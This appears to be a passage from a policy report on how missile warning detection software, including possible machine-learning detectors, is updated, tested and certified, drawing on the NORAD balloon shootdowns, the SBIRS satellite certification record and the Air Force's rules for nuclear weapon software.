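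Officials then disclosed that four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States, three of them during the Trump administration. In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), VanHerck admitted that NORAD "did not detect those threats" and called this a gap in awareness. Intelligence agencies identified the balloons afterwards by other means. Good Morning America (2023) pointed out that this would help explain why several former Trump officials said they had never heard of them. Given what NORAD changed next, it is reasonable to guess that the velocity gates had hidden these balloons, though VanHerck did not say so.

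In the days after the shootdown, NORAD adjusted some of the gates so that its radars would show smaller and slower objects. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects*, described the aim as picking up "more slow-moving objects". Detections rose within the week. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defence secretary who briefed reporters with VanHerck, said the radar changes "may at least partly explain the increase". VanHerck added that crews were on heightened alert. NORAD published no count of detections before and after, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new settings from that of crews looking harder.

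### Three shootdowns in three days

On 9 February ground radar detected an object flying at 40,000 feet off northern Alaska, and a fighter shot it down the next day, according to Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023). On 11 February an F-22 shot down another object over the Yukon. A Pentagon memo described it as a small metallic balloon with a payload hanging below, according to CTV News' *Image released of mysterious object shot down over Yukon in 2023*.

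NORAD had more trouble with the object that an F-16 shot down over Lake Huron on 12 February. Radar operators had first noticed it the previous afternoon, about 70 miles north of the US border. Fighters searched for it over Montana at dusk but found nothing. The operators then lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, near Wisconsin, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object. Even at close range the pilots were unsure what it was. One said over the radio, "I wouldn't really call it a balloon," but one of them later decided to call it a balloon.

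VanHerck judged that none of the three posed a military threat. Dalton said they had flown low enough to endanger airliners and had passed near sensitive military sites. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the next day that officials had no indication that the objects were being used to spy but could not rule it out, according to CNN's *Adm. John Kirby Gives Briefing On Chinese Spy Balloon* (2023). Before that month, NORAD had never shot anything down in defence of the continent.

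The objects were almost certainly harmless balloons. In May 2026 the Pentagon released infrared video of the Lake Huron shootdown, which shows a roughly round object with a line dangling from it (Trevithick, 2026, *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s*). A Canadian air force report had suggested that the Lake Huron object was a weather balloon launched from Michigan and that the Yukon object was a "pico" balloon, a tiny balloon flown by amateur radio enthusiasts. Sean Kirkpatrick, former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three were balloons. Some doubt remains about who owned them. The general in charge of NORAD's Canadian region said that a white balloon shot down in the north belonged to "either research or a state actor".

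For years, NORAD had sent up fighters to check radar contacts that turned out to be birds, weather or nothing anyone could identify. But after the filter change, a kind of object appearing on radar for the first time might have been common in the sky for years. After NORAD had shot down all three objects, a reporter asked VanHerck whether dozens or hundreds of similar ones had crossed US airspace before. VanHerck replied that it was possible but that the data to answer the question was not available yet, and promised that NORAD would look through its records.

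### Harm from old software and from new

At Dhahran, a Patriot battery without the software fix failed to engage a missile that killed 28 people, whereas the three shootdowns after NORAD changed its radar filters hurt nobody. But updating software is not always safer, because the harm from an unfamiliar detection depends on how people respond to it. NORAD had most of a day to consider the Lake Huron object and could send pilots to look at it. If an updated missile detector reported three strange tracks in three days, leaders would have minutes to assess each one.

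The 2023 detections would also have passed the check that exposed the false alarm of November 1979, a comparison with the sensors' direct feeds. The balloons were real, so a second sensor would have confirmed them. A test of the new gates might have correctly shown that they detected slow objects well, but NORAD needed to know how many harmless balloons cross the continent in an ordinary week. NORAD might have been able to estimate this by replaying old radar data through the new settings, if the radars had stored the echoes they filtered out. At least some useful data survived, since VanHerck said that NORAD had reconstructed the flights of earlier high-altitude balloons.

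In both cases officials had warning of the problem before they changed the software in use, but did not treat it as urgent until something had gone wrong. The Army had the Israeli data for two weeks before the Scud struck. The US government briefed Congress on China's balloon programme in August 2022, about six months before NORAD adjusted the gates. Asked about this at the Department of Defense briefing, VanHerck said that NORAD had not seen a need to change the gates then. Dalton added that the earlier briefings had gone through intelligence channels, and that the 2023 balloon was different because it crossed the whole continent.

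But updating software in a hurry is also risky, as Skeel's account of the unfinished Patriot update shows. NORAD changed its filters within days of the Chinese balloon and had to decide how to respond to the new detections before anyone had studied them. After the war, the Army improved its testing with an endurance test to see whether long runs caused other faults. A similar test before the war might have revealed the problem with long run times, but probably not the mismatch that a later update introduced.

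Patriot defended small areas against short-range missiles, and NORAD was policing airspace when it found the balloons, so neither case involved strategic missile warning. According to the Department of Defense, Scud launch warnings from satellites and other sources caused at least 60 false alarms in the region around Kuwait during the Gulf War. Troops responded by putting on chemical suits and taking cover. Those false alarms were acceptable in exchange for a few minutes' warning of a Scud, but 60 false reports of an attack on the United States in six weeks would be intolerable.

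Neither case involved a learned model. Operators could presumably return NORAD's velocity gates to their earlier settings. The Dhahran fault depended on how long the computer had been running. Once someone looked for the clock error, a few lines of arithmetic predicted the resulting tracking error to the metre, and GAO's auditors could check the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. No comparable calculation would show which missiles a retrained detector will miss. Neither case provides the error rates that a formula for balancing the two harms would need.

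Patriot's original inability to engage the Al-Hussein is the closest match to a stale detector, because Iraq had fielded a missile too fast for the software to handle. The Army fixed the problem in less than a week with help from intelligence agencies, but it knew which missile to prepare for and had more than five months before Iraq fired one at its troops.

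## Certifying the SBIRS infrared satellites for strategic warning

The Army corrected Patriot's software in five days during the Gulf War. Changes to the infrared satellites that watch for a nuclear attack take much longer to enter full service, partly because US Strategic Command has to certify that their warnings are good enough for decisions about nuclear war. GEO-1, the first satellite of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) in geostationary orbit, was launched in May 2011 and was certified in August 2013.

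### What Strategic Command certifies

When Strategic Command certified the first SBIRS sensor in December 2008, SatNews reported that the sensor and its ground systems had shown they could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous" warning. SI 534-16, the command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, also requires the information to be continuous. Hayes quotes no numerical limits for these qualities, such as a maximum delay or an acceptable rate of false reports.

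The certificate covers the ground systems as well as the satellite. In 2008 the command was preparing to certify the messages that ground software produced by combining data from the new sensor and the older Defense Support Program satellites, according to *Space-Based Infrared System, High Component (SBIRS HIGH)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). In 2013 the command certified GEO-1's space and ground systems together. Retraining a detector in the ground station would therefore affect the certificate even if the satellite stayed the same.

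Under SI 534-16, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office must ensure that warning data reach the President and military leaders in line with the Joint Chiefs' rules for ITW/AA, the network that warns leaders of an attack on North America. It does this through "strict control of the architectures and operational procedures", exercised by Operations Review Boards and Configuration Control Boards, which have separate instructions. Judging by their names, the review boards examine how crews use the system, and the control boards decide on changes to equipment, software and connections. The office also argues for new warning capabilities, so it has reason to want a better detector as well as to be careful about installing one.

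The command certifies SBIRS data twice, once for ITW/AA and once for the Theater Event System, the network that warns troops about short-range missiles. The control station at Buckley serves both networks and sends its reports over separate links. A retrained detector shared by the two networks would have to be fast enough for theatre commanders while still meeting the stricter standard for strategic warning. Engineers could give each network its own reporting threshold, but would then have to test both.

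Newer rules may have replaced parts of the redacted 2011 instruction, and the offices and boards may have changed. But the general framework lasted at least another decade, since a directive from Space Operations Command (2022) still describes the missile warning units as part of ITW/AA.

### From launch to certification

The table shows how long the main parts of SBIRS took to enter service. HEO-1 and HEO-2 are infrared sensors carried by other satellites in highly elliptical orbits. Block 10, Block 20 and SBR 23-1 are releases for the fixed ground stations, and S2E2 is a mobile ground station. A dash marks a date that the test reports and announcements do not give.

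| System | Launched, or testing began | Accepted for operations | Certified by Strategic Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEO-1 | In orbit by 2007 | By November 2008 | December 2008 |
| HEO-2 | 2008 | By July 2009 | August 2009 |
| GEO-1 | 7 May 2011 | 17 May 2013 | 23 August 2013 |
| GEO-2 | 19 March 2013 | 25 November 2013 | – |
| Block 10 | 30 January 2016 | December 2016 | – |
| Block 20 | 5 December 2018 | 29 August 2019 | – |
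| SBR 23-1 | – | By April 2024 | – |
| S2E2 | – | 25 April 2025 | – |

GEO-1 has the most complete public record. DOT&E reported in 2012 that engineers spent about the first year after launch checking the satellite and tuning its sensors for missile warning. The Air Force and its testers then ran integrated tests from June to August 2012. A trial period followed from 27 September to 27 November, with the formal operational evaluation in the first two weeks.

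The trial put live data from GEO-1's scanning sensor into operational networks for the first time, according to SpaceNews. Military users were receiving the data before Strategic Command had certified it, though they still had the older satellites. The trial was therefore not shadow running, in which a new version's output never reaches users.

The system detected and reported every missile event in the tests, real and simulated. But the testers found a deficiency in its suitability, which covers matters such as reliability and maintenance. The details are classified. According to DOT&E, the Air Force had to fix the problem and run a second trial from 15 April to 17 May 2013. It accepted GEO-1 on the last day of that trial, and Strategic Command certified the system 98 days later.

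Some known problems remained after certification. In its 2013 report, DOT&E found that the Air Force had fully addressed one of nine earlier recommendations and made too little progress on three. One open recommendation was to verify that new procedures had fixed reliability problems linked to the system's configuration. Three years later, DOT&E judged that the Air Force had resolved or made significant progress on all nine.

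Certification went faster for the second copy of each design. The Air Force accepted GEO-2 eight months after launch, four months before its trial was originally due to start, according to SatNews' *USAF Air Force Space Command* (2013). For HEO-2, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only Strategic Command's approval remained once the Air Force had accepted the sensor, and SatNews reported that approval a month later. In both cases, testers had already examined a sensor of the same kind and the ground software that processed its data. Retraining a detector instead changes the software and leaves the satellites the same.

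### How much of the delay came from certification

GEO-1 was certified 839 days after launch. Strategic Command's final decision took 98 of those days, or 12 percent. The second trial and the pause to fix the deficiency together took 171 days. Certification took about ten months if it includes all the testing from June 2012 onwards and the final decision, but not the pause for repairs.

These periods are short compared with the delay before launch. The Pentagon originally planned to launch the first satellite, GEO-1, in 2002. By 2008 it expected to do so in December 2009, and the estimated cost of the programme had risen from $4.2 billion to more than $10.4 billion, according to GAO's *DOD's Goals for Resolving Space Based Infrared System Software Problems Are Ambitious* (2008). GEO-1 launched nine years late, and Strategic Command certified it three months after the Air Force accepted it.

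Faulty software caused much of the later delay. GEO-1's flight software, which controls the satellite and monitors its health, began in 1996 as a Lockheed Martin research project to develop software that many spacecraft could reuse. It failed repeatedly in January 2007, when engineers tested it in a chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of space. The faults affected the timing of stored programs and the way processors shared control. The Air Force decided to redesign the software, which was estimated to add 15 months and $414 million.

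Lockheed Martin gave itself a 50 percent chance of finishing the spacecraft software in time for a launch in December 2009. One outside contractor put the chance at 5 percent, and another put it at less than 10 percent. The Pentagon waived some of its rules for disciplined software development to save time, and GAO warned that this added risk. The satellite launched 17 months late. None of this software decided whether a heat source was a missile, so the episode shows how hard spacecraft software can be to develop, but not how long it takes to approve software that detects missiles.

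DOT&E's *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) High* shows that in 2004 the programme still expected HEO-1 to be certified in 2005. Certification came three years later, for several reasons. The sensor's delivery was delayed by at least ten months because engineers had to make 39 changes to reduce electromagnetic noise that threatened the host satellite, according to GAO's *Despite Restructuring, SBIRS High Program Remains at Risk* (2003). Tests in May 2003 also revealed software faults that affected the sensor's ability to keep the Earth in view and track missiles.

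Once HEO-1 was in orbit, the ground software became the main limit on the system. DOT&E's 2007 report described the sensor as better than expected, but the software appeared to be holding back overall performance. This was still the case a year later, shortly before certification. The delay was longer for GEO-1, which carries a second sensor that stares at chosen areas instead of scanning. The ground stations could not integrate that sensor's data until Block 10 entered service in December 2016, more than five years after launch.

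Certification required some work that the programme started late. According to DOT&E, the test team began the certification part of its test plan only in July 2005, halfway through the year in which it had hoped to finish. DOT&E's 2006 report criticised delays in producing the test scenarios and simulations. A less demanding standard might have required fewer of them. But the programme had known about the standard for years, and the hardware was late anyway, so an easier standard probably would not have brought HEO-1 into service much sooner. The testers made up some time at the end by using the contractor's tests and the trial period as evidence for the operational evaluation. This got the data to users about six weeks early, according to SatNews (2008).

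*Development Testing of Space Based Infrared System Mission-Critical Software* (2003), by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, reported that SBIRS managers had no tool for tracing each user requirement to the test that showed the software met it, although Air Force rules called for one. The contractor, not the government, signed off several critical tests that decided whether software could move to the next stage. Some test reports compared results with the wrong requirements and did not record what happened to the faults found. The programme director agreed to create the tracing tool but replied that the programme office already approved all critical system test plans and reports.

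Requirements would be harder to trace with a learned detector, because it has no particular lines of code for detecting, say, dim missiles. The record would have to link the dim-missile requirement to the relevant training examples and test results, and someone would have to update it at every retraining.

The Inspector General also objected to an interim authority to operate, a temporary security approval, for a centre that would test the HEO sensors. A security official issued it in November 2002, before the security tests were complete, and the programme planned to renew it every year until 2010. The evaluators noted that without verified security controls nobody could be sure the centre's test data were correct, and certification depends on such data.

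### How later ground software entered service

The Air Force tested Block 10 in the summer of 2016 while the old ground system ran in parallel. Testers used real missile events, simulated satellite data and playbacks of earlier events, according to DOT&E. Acceptance came about eleven months after integrated testing began.

Block 20 is the closest public example in SBIRS of a change to the detector itself. It improved how the ground software suppressed clutter and background, so that the system could detect dimmer targets. There is no public evidence that it used machine learning. Testing and acceptance took just under nine months, and DOT&E estimated that the testers had saved 37 days by collecting much of their evidence during the contractor's tests.

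The Air Force accepted Block 20 on 29 August 2019, the day after its test centre finished a classified report and before DOT&E had completed its own. DOT&E's first impression was that the software "performed well", although it missed the required thresholds on some measures. The testers also could not imitate some "emerging threats to SBIRS". That phrase may mean new missiles or attacks on the system itself, such as jamming or hacking. If it means new missiles, the Air Force accepted Block 20 without knowing how well it would detect some of the weapons that made an update necessary.

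Even a change of computers can require a trial. The SBR 23-1 release, also called ViPER, replaced obsolete hardware and moved the old software onto virtual machines running Linux. Satellite Evolution reported that Space Operations Command accepted it after a trial period. The announcement mentions no change to how the software detects missiles. According to the announcement, crews can now install security updates without interrupting operations, and new capabilities will arrive faster.

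S2E2 consists of transportable ground stations that can process SBIRS data and keep working during a nuclear war. It replaces a mobile system built for the older satellites. In 2016 the Air Force expected delivery in late 2019, but the Space Force did not accept S2E2 until April 2025, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*. Space Systems Command lists ITW/AA among the networks that S2E2 supports, but its announcement does not mention certification by Strategic Command.

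It is therefore unclear whether Strategic Command issues a new certificate for each ground release. It may do so without publicity, or a configuration control board may approve the change under the existing certificate. For retrained software, a board that could approve new versions within agreed limits might act in weeks, whereas a full certification like GEO-1's would add months to every update.

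Major releases of the fixed ground software have come 32 to 56 months apart, with an average of about 44 months. The version that supported GEO-1 entered service in May 2013, Block 10 in December 2016, Block 20 in August 2019 and SBR 23-1 by about April 2024. Smaller releases may have come in between without an announcement, and the software's successor, FORGE, may change the pace.

If a learned detector could change only with these major releases, its training data would be old for most of its service life. Suppose engineers had to stop adding examples nine months before acceptance, to leave time for tests as long as those for Block 20. The newest example would be nine months old when the detector entered service and 53 months old when the next version replaced it. If an adversary fielded a new missile soon after the cut-off, the detector in service would have no training on that missile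 for more than four years.

### An acceptance test based on the official errors

SI 534-16 defines four kinds of reporting error that a retrained detector could be tested for. They are false reports, mission failures (missed events), mistyping that remains in the final report, and double releases, in which one station reports the same missile under two track numbers. A detector might cause a double release by losing a missile between stages and starting a new track when the next stage lights. The definitions apply to the Theater Event System, and the public text gives no equivalent list for ITW/AA, but the same errors could occur in strategic warning.

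A test could start with a fixed set of recordings that engineers had kept out of the training data. The set would need to include launches of older missiles, launches of the new one and long stretches of background with no launch. Recordings of the new missile might be scarce. In 2004 the SBIRS programme was developing a tool called Simulation Over Recorded Data to supplement the launches that satellites happened to observe and to simulate large attacks. Judging by its name, it probably added artificial missiles to real recordings. The accuracy of a simulated launch would depend on how well the engineers knew the new missile's plume.

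The testers would then run the certified baseline and the retrained version on the same recordings and count each kind of error. These results are invented:

| Error | Certified baseline | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed launches of older missiles, out of 400 | 2 | 6 |
| Missed launches of the new missile, out of 40 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistyped launches | 9 | 7 |
| Double releases | 1 | 1 |
| False reports in 30 days of background | 1 | 1 |

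The retrained version misses fewer launches overall, 8 instead of 20, but it misses three times as many older missiles. Its miss rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent for those and falls from 45 to 5 percent for the new missile. Which version would perform better in service depends on how common the new missile is. The two would miss equally many launches if it made up about 2.4 percent of the total, so if the adversary has only a handful of new missiles, the update would increase the number of missed launches. Strategic Command would therefore need a separate limit on the miss rate for each missile type, set before the test so that nobody could adjust it to fit the result.

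The official categories cover only what operators release or fail to release. A retrained detector could therefore produce ten times as many false tracks and still score well if the crew had time to discard them all. Testers should count the detector's output both before and after the crew reviews it. They should also repeat the test under wartime rules. In peacetime an operator at a theatre warning station must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander can reduce this to one. Testers should set a separate limit on delay, since a correct report can still arrive too late.

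The criteria for releasing a report can go out of date. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive, says that its definitions came from operational launches. A new missile might behave differently enough to fall outside them. Under the 2011 wording, such a missile would not meet the criteria, so missing it would not count as a mission failure, and reporting it correctly would count as a false report. The 2004 directive avoided the second problem by calling a report false only if the event also had not happened. The current criteria are not public and may be broad enough to cover such a missile, but someone would have to check this before using them to judge a retrained detector.

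Testing also cannot rule out a fault that appears only in service. If a system problem produces false reports, SI 534-16 requires the theatre station to prevent more of them, if necessary by shutting off its reporting system until the problem is fixed. A shutdown would stop reports of real launches too, so a crew using a retrained detector would need the previous certified version ready to run in its place.

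## The US Air Force rules for nuclear weapon software

The public parts of Strategic Command's 2011 instruction define the reporting errors a warning station must avoid, but they do not explain how to inspect the software used to produce the reports. The Department of the Air Force has published such rules for nuclear weapon software. Its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119), a 60-page manual issued in 2020 and last amended in August 2022, covers how engineers must write the software, who must check it and what must happen when it changes. The manual probably does not apply to a missile warning detector, but it is the strictest public model for approving changes to one.

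### Whether the manual covers a warning detector

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. Most of its rules concern critical signals, which are actions or messages that help ready a weapon for use or return it to a safe state. One critical signal starts a missile's rocket motors, and another separates a bomb from an aircraft. A safing command puts the weapon into a state in which it cannot detonate.

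The manual requires every critical signal to begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person, which it calls human intent. A warning detector operates before that act. It reports that missiles may be coming, and commanders assess the report before the President decides whether to order a launch. The manual exempts aircraft mission planning software, which helps to prepare an attack, because the human intent comes from the operator who enters the targeting data into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, a detector that reports only to people needs no certification under the manual.

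The word "monitor" almost certainly refers to checking the status of the Air Force's own weapons, since the manual is about those, although a detector arguably monitors an enemy's use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (DoD Instruction 3150.02, 2024) contains the safety standards that all the services must meet. It defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, personnel and vehicles. The definition does not mention warning sensors. For nuclear command and control, the instruction refers to a classified directive, which may set its own rules for warning software.

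A detector could come under the manual if engineers connected it more closely to the weapons. If launch-control software passed on a launch order only when the detector had reported an attack, the detector would help validate a critical signal, and the manual requires its most demanding check for software that does so. It requires the same check for any program that shares unpartitioned memory with software handling critical signals, even if the two never exchange data. If the detector only sent messages to such software, the Air Force Safety Center would decide how much checking it needed. A detector that could launch missiles by itself would break the manual's rules, because software may issue the final signal only after two distinct human actions.

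The manual's idea of safety suits weapons better than warning systems. Applied to warning software, its rules would protect leaders from false alarms better than from missed attacks. The manual treats a failure to pass on a launch signal as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. If software finds a fault it cannot recover from, it must stop all critical signals and return to a known safe state. This keeps a bomb safe, but a detector that reports nothing during an attack has failed. The manual also does not count slow processing of launch signals as a safety concern, although a late warning may be useless.

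### Three levels of checking

The Safety Center's nuclear weapons branch decides which of three checks a piece of software needs: Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, or Nuclear Safety Regression Testing.

| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or a body the programme office chooses |
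| What they look for | Any unsafe behaviour, including sabotage | Failures to meet the safety requirements | Side effects of a change on critical signals |
| Whose tests they use | Their own | Their own or the developer's | The developer's |
| Typical trigger | Software starts, alters or validates a critical signal | Software carries critical signals or targeting data, or tests weapon components | A change to other software that connects to critical software |

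For the first two checks, the checkers must be independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work. The two groups cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. A former checker may not join the development team for three years or the length of the last release cycle, whichever is longer. If major releases are up to 56 months apart, as in the SBIRS ground software, the ban could last that long.

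The checkers must also keep their test plans and methods from the developers, and their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found a fault. This secrecy is especially useful for a learned detector. If developers find out which recordings it failed on, they can add them to the training data, and the next version may pass without getting any better at detecting launches it has not seen. But the developers need some information to fix the problem, so the checkers could report, for example, that the detector misses dim launches over bright cloud, without sharing the recordings.

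In a technical evaluation, the checkers assume that any faults are accidental. In a cross-check analysis, they also look for planted faults, and they must protect their own tools and records from tampering. For a learned detector, they would need to examine the training data too, since an insider could make the detector miss a type of missile by labelling examples of it as harmless.

Independent checkers must check critical software again if it changes after certification. When they repeat a cross-check analysis, they must examine the modification and every component that connects to the modified software. Unchanged software also needs a new check if it is moved to a different processor or rebuilt with different tools. Transferring the old SBIRS ground software to virtual machines would therefore have required a new check if the software had been nuclear critical, the manual's term for software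 that can affect a critical signal or block a safing command. A companion manual from the Department of the Air Force sets a similar rule for ordinary equipment used with nuclear weapons, requiring the Safety Center to approve modifications that could affect the equipment's steering, brakes or software.

Regression testing is quicker because the developer reruns existing tests of the critical signals and of the connections to critical software. It is enough when the Safety Center judges that a change is unlikely to affect nuclear functions, or when developers rebuild critical software without changing it and can show that the result is identical to the certified version. A retrained detector would not meet the second condition because its parameters would be different.

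The manual lets developers update constants in test equipment without a new technical evaluation if the constants only set the limits of a test. Adjusting a detector's reporting threshold is somewhat similar, but this exemption covers only test equipment, and retraining alters far more than a limit.

The rules for navigation software suggest a way to approve updates faster. If a weapon combines two independent navigation sources that rely on different physics, such as an inertial system and a radar, the sources may not need a technical evaluation, but the software that combines them would most likely need a cross-check analysis. Missile warning could follow the same approach, with lighter checks for an infrared detector whose reports a radar can contradict and the strictest checks for the software that merges the two. The case for lighter checks would be weaker for the first minutes of a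 missile's flight, before any radar can detect it.

### What each new version would have to go through

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last amended in March 2026, describes the approval process. The programme manager first submits a statement of how the change might affect certification. If the reviewers find no effect, they confirm this in a letter and the process ends. Otherwise, the programme manager and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center agree on a plan that lists the required tests and documents.

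Approval then consists of design certification, which includes the Safety Center's decision on the software, and operational certification, which establishes that a unit's personnel can use the system safely. The Nuclear Weapons Center adds the approved item to a master list, which it updates on the last working day of each month, or sooner if operations require it. If a later change alters the item's certification status, the item must go through the whole process again.

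If a detector were nuclear critical, every retrained version would have to go through this process. The instruction does not give a typical duration, but the independent checks would probably take much longer than the wait for the monthly list.

Under the manual, the Safety Center certifies a release as a whole, so a programme could not get approval for a new detector separately from the software around it. The center may reject a release with known safety problems even if the developers promise to fix them later. Warning-mission certification seems to have been more flexible, since Strategic Command certified GEO-1 while several of the testers' recommendations were still open. A weapon programme can ask for a deviation from one of the manual's requirements, but it has to assess the risk and get the responsible official to formally accept that risk.

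### Applying the rules to a neural network

The manual does not mention machine learning, so how it would apply to a neural network can only be inferred from its general rules. A neural network turns a sensor image into numbers, multiplies them by stored parameters called weights, adds up the results and repeats this over several layers. The program that does this arithmetic can be short and easy to read, but the weights contain what the network has learned, and even a small network may have a million of them.

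The manual defines software to include configuration files, external parameters and data files that affect how a weapon operates. The weights are software under that definition, so retraining produces new software even if nobody edits the program.

A frozen model could easily meet several of the rules. For example, software must not be able to modify its own instructions, and a frozen model does not modify anything. A detector that kept learning in service might also technically comply with this rule, because it would change its weights, not its instructions. But the Air Force may field only the exact configuration it has certified, and the detector would no longer match that configuration after its first update.

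Other rules would be a nuisance for engineers but not a serious obstacle. New software must be written in Ada, C or C++. Engineers usually train networks in Python, but they can rewrite the arithmetic of a finished network in C. They would have to avoid just-in-time compilation, in which the computer translates a program into machine code while running it, because the translated code may differ from one run to the next. The program must not request more memory after it has started, which is easy for a network of fixed size. General-purpose computers may not run software that affects critical signals, so an ordinary server would not be acceptable.

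At the end of a cross-check analysis or technical evaluation, the checkers should rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's version. For a frozen model, they could compile the program and check that the weights file matches the one they tested. This would show that nobody had swapped the model, but not that the weights came from the stated training data.

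To show where the weights came from, the checkers would have to repeat the training and get identical weights. This is difficult partly because training normally uses random numbers, and partly because computers round off after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Processors that share the work may add the numbers in a different order each time. Developers can keep both the random numbers and the order the same in every run, but this usually slows the training. If they planned for this from the start and kept all the data and tools, a frozen model could probably pass even the stricter comparison.

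The hardest rule to meet is that source code, including code that another program generated, should be intelligible and easy to audit. Auditors could read all million of the network's weights and still not know which heat sources it would classify as missiles. They could not rely on the developer's description of the model alone, because the manual does not allow documentation to be the only basis for an evaluation. A developer could argue that weights are data and not source code, so the rule covers only the short program that uses them. The Safety Center might accept this, especially as the manual uses "should" here and not "shall", which marks its firmest requirements, but it would do little to help the auditors.

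Some of the manual's tests would also reveal less about a neural network than about ordinary software. The manual recommends measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, to find unused code. In a conventional detector, a line that handles night launches will not run until someone tests a night launch. A neural network runs nearly the same lines for every image, so one test image could produce almost complete coverage without showing how the network handles any other.

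Developers must also divide software by function and trace each safety requirement to the smallest unit of code, but with a neural network they could trace a requirement only to the network as a whole.

The cross-check team has to confirm that the system does only what it has authority to do. Under the manual, the team can check one kind of algorithm, which spreads wear across a memory chip, by testing every possible combination of addresses. Nobody could test an image detector that way, because even a 16-by-16-pixel picture with 256 brightness levels has 256²⁵⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁶¹⁶. The team could test only a sample and estimate the error rate from it.

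An estimated error rate might still be compatible with the safety standards the manual is meant to enforce. In its 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, without absolute assurance that it will never happen. A well-tested network could in principle meet that standard, but it would be difficult to check with the manual's methods, which depend on people being able to read the code.

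Developers could make approval easier by using a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, which sorts tracks using yes-or-no questions about speed or brightness. A decision tree can also learn from data, and an auditor can follow every branch, but it might be less accurate than a neural network.

They could also add a simple safeguard. For weapons, the manual suggests a small device that monitors a regular message from the main processor and switches off all critical functions if the message stops. A warning system could have a few readable rules that reject any track with a physically impossible speed or position. These rules would prevent some false alarms, but they could not detect a missile the network had missed.

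### Continuous delivery and one-way data flows

In continuous delivery, developers release small updates often, and each update goes into service only if it passes automated tests. The 2022 amendment added an attachment on this practice. The Department of the Air Force forbids it for any software that needs a cross-check analysis or a technical evaluation, because nuclear certification requires a second organisation to check the software, whereas continuous delivery treats the developer's own tests as sufficient. According to the attachment, regulators of aviation and nuclear power also require independent verification. The next section describes continuous delivery in missile warning.

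A programme may use continuous delivery for its non-critical software if that software cannot affect the critical software. The two must run on separate processors or under an operating system that strictly separates their memory. Critical software may send out information about its status, but it must not receive data or commands from software that developers update continuously. It must send the information automatically, since answering a request would mean accepting a message from outside. The connection must be one-way, which rules out a shared data line with a controller directing the traffic.

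An independent organisation reviews the design and the release process, and regression tests must run automatically at every release. If the Safety Center is satisfied with these arrangements, it should let the programme update the non-critical software without certifying each version. The Center can still order new checks of the critical software if many small changes have accumulated around it.

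A detector that feeds critical software fails this test because its output travels in the forbidden direction. In the earlier example, launch-control software passes on an order only if the detector has reported an attack. Installing a retrained detector could therefore change when the launch-control software acts, even though nobody has altered the launch-control code. Encrypting the detector's messages or checking their format would not help, because a false report would arrive intact and in the correct format.

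If an officer reads the detector's report on a screen and then enters a command into the launch-control software, no data passes directly from one program to the other, so the attachment, read literally, would allow continuous updates to the detector. But this relies on the officer to catch a bad report, possibly with only a few minutes and no other evidence. For missile warning, it would be safer to apply the strict rules to any software that can change what commanders are told about an attack.

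That would include the detector, the software that merges reports from several sensors and the software that formats messages. The false alarms of June 1980 came from the formatting stage, after the main computer had produced correct results. The archive of recordings, the tools for replaying old launches and the computers used for training could stay outside. They could receive copies of live data through a one-way link, and engineers could change them every day.

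Engineers could then retrain a detector as often as they liked without changing the certified baseline. When they had a version worth using, they would freeze it, submit it to the independent checkers, and install it in the warning system only if the checkers approved it. This would speed up development, but the final check would take as long as before.

### The 2024 standards and the planned rewrite

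The Department of Defense reissued Instruction 3150.02 on 17 December 2024 and updated the four standards behind the manual. The first three are still to prevent an accidental nuclear yield, deliberate unauthorised use and inadvertent use. The fourth, which used to require adequate security for nuclear weapons, now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or its unauthorised arming or launch. In the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

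The new wording seems broad enough to cover someone who tampers with a learned model or its training data. But it applies only where the tampering could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon, so sabotage of a warning detector not connected to the weapons would probably not be covered. The changes do not take effect until the department and the services have revised their own rules, and the Air Force's software manual still quotes the old standards.

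The Air Force has started to rewrite the manual. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 experts from the service, other government bodies and industry met for three days to work on it. They wanted to give programmes more flexibility and to keep up with new technology and cyber requirements. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Safety Center's weapons division, promised to help programmes comply with the standards "without slowing you down". A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) shows the meeting under way at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, on 4 June 2025. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition later that year.

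It does not appear to have done so. In July 2026 its publications website still carried the 2020 edition with the 2022 amendment, and there is no public sign of a newer one. The certification instruction that the Air Force changed in March 2026 still cites the manual's 2012 edition.

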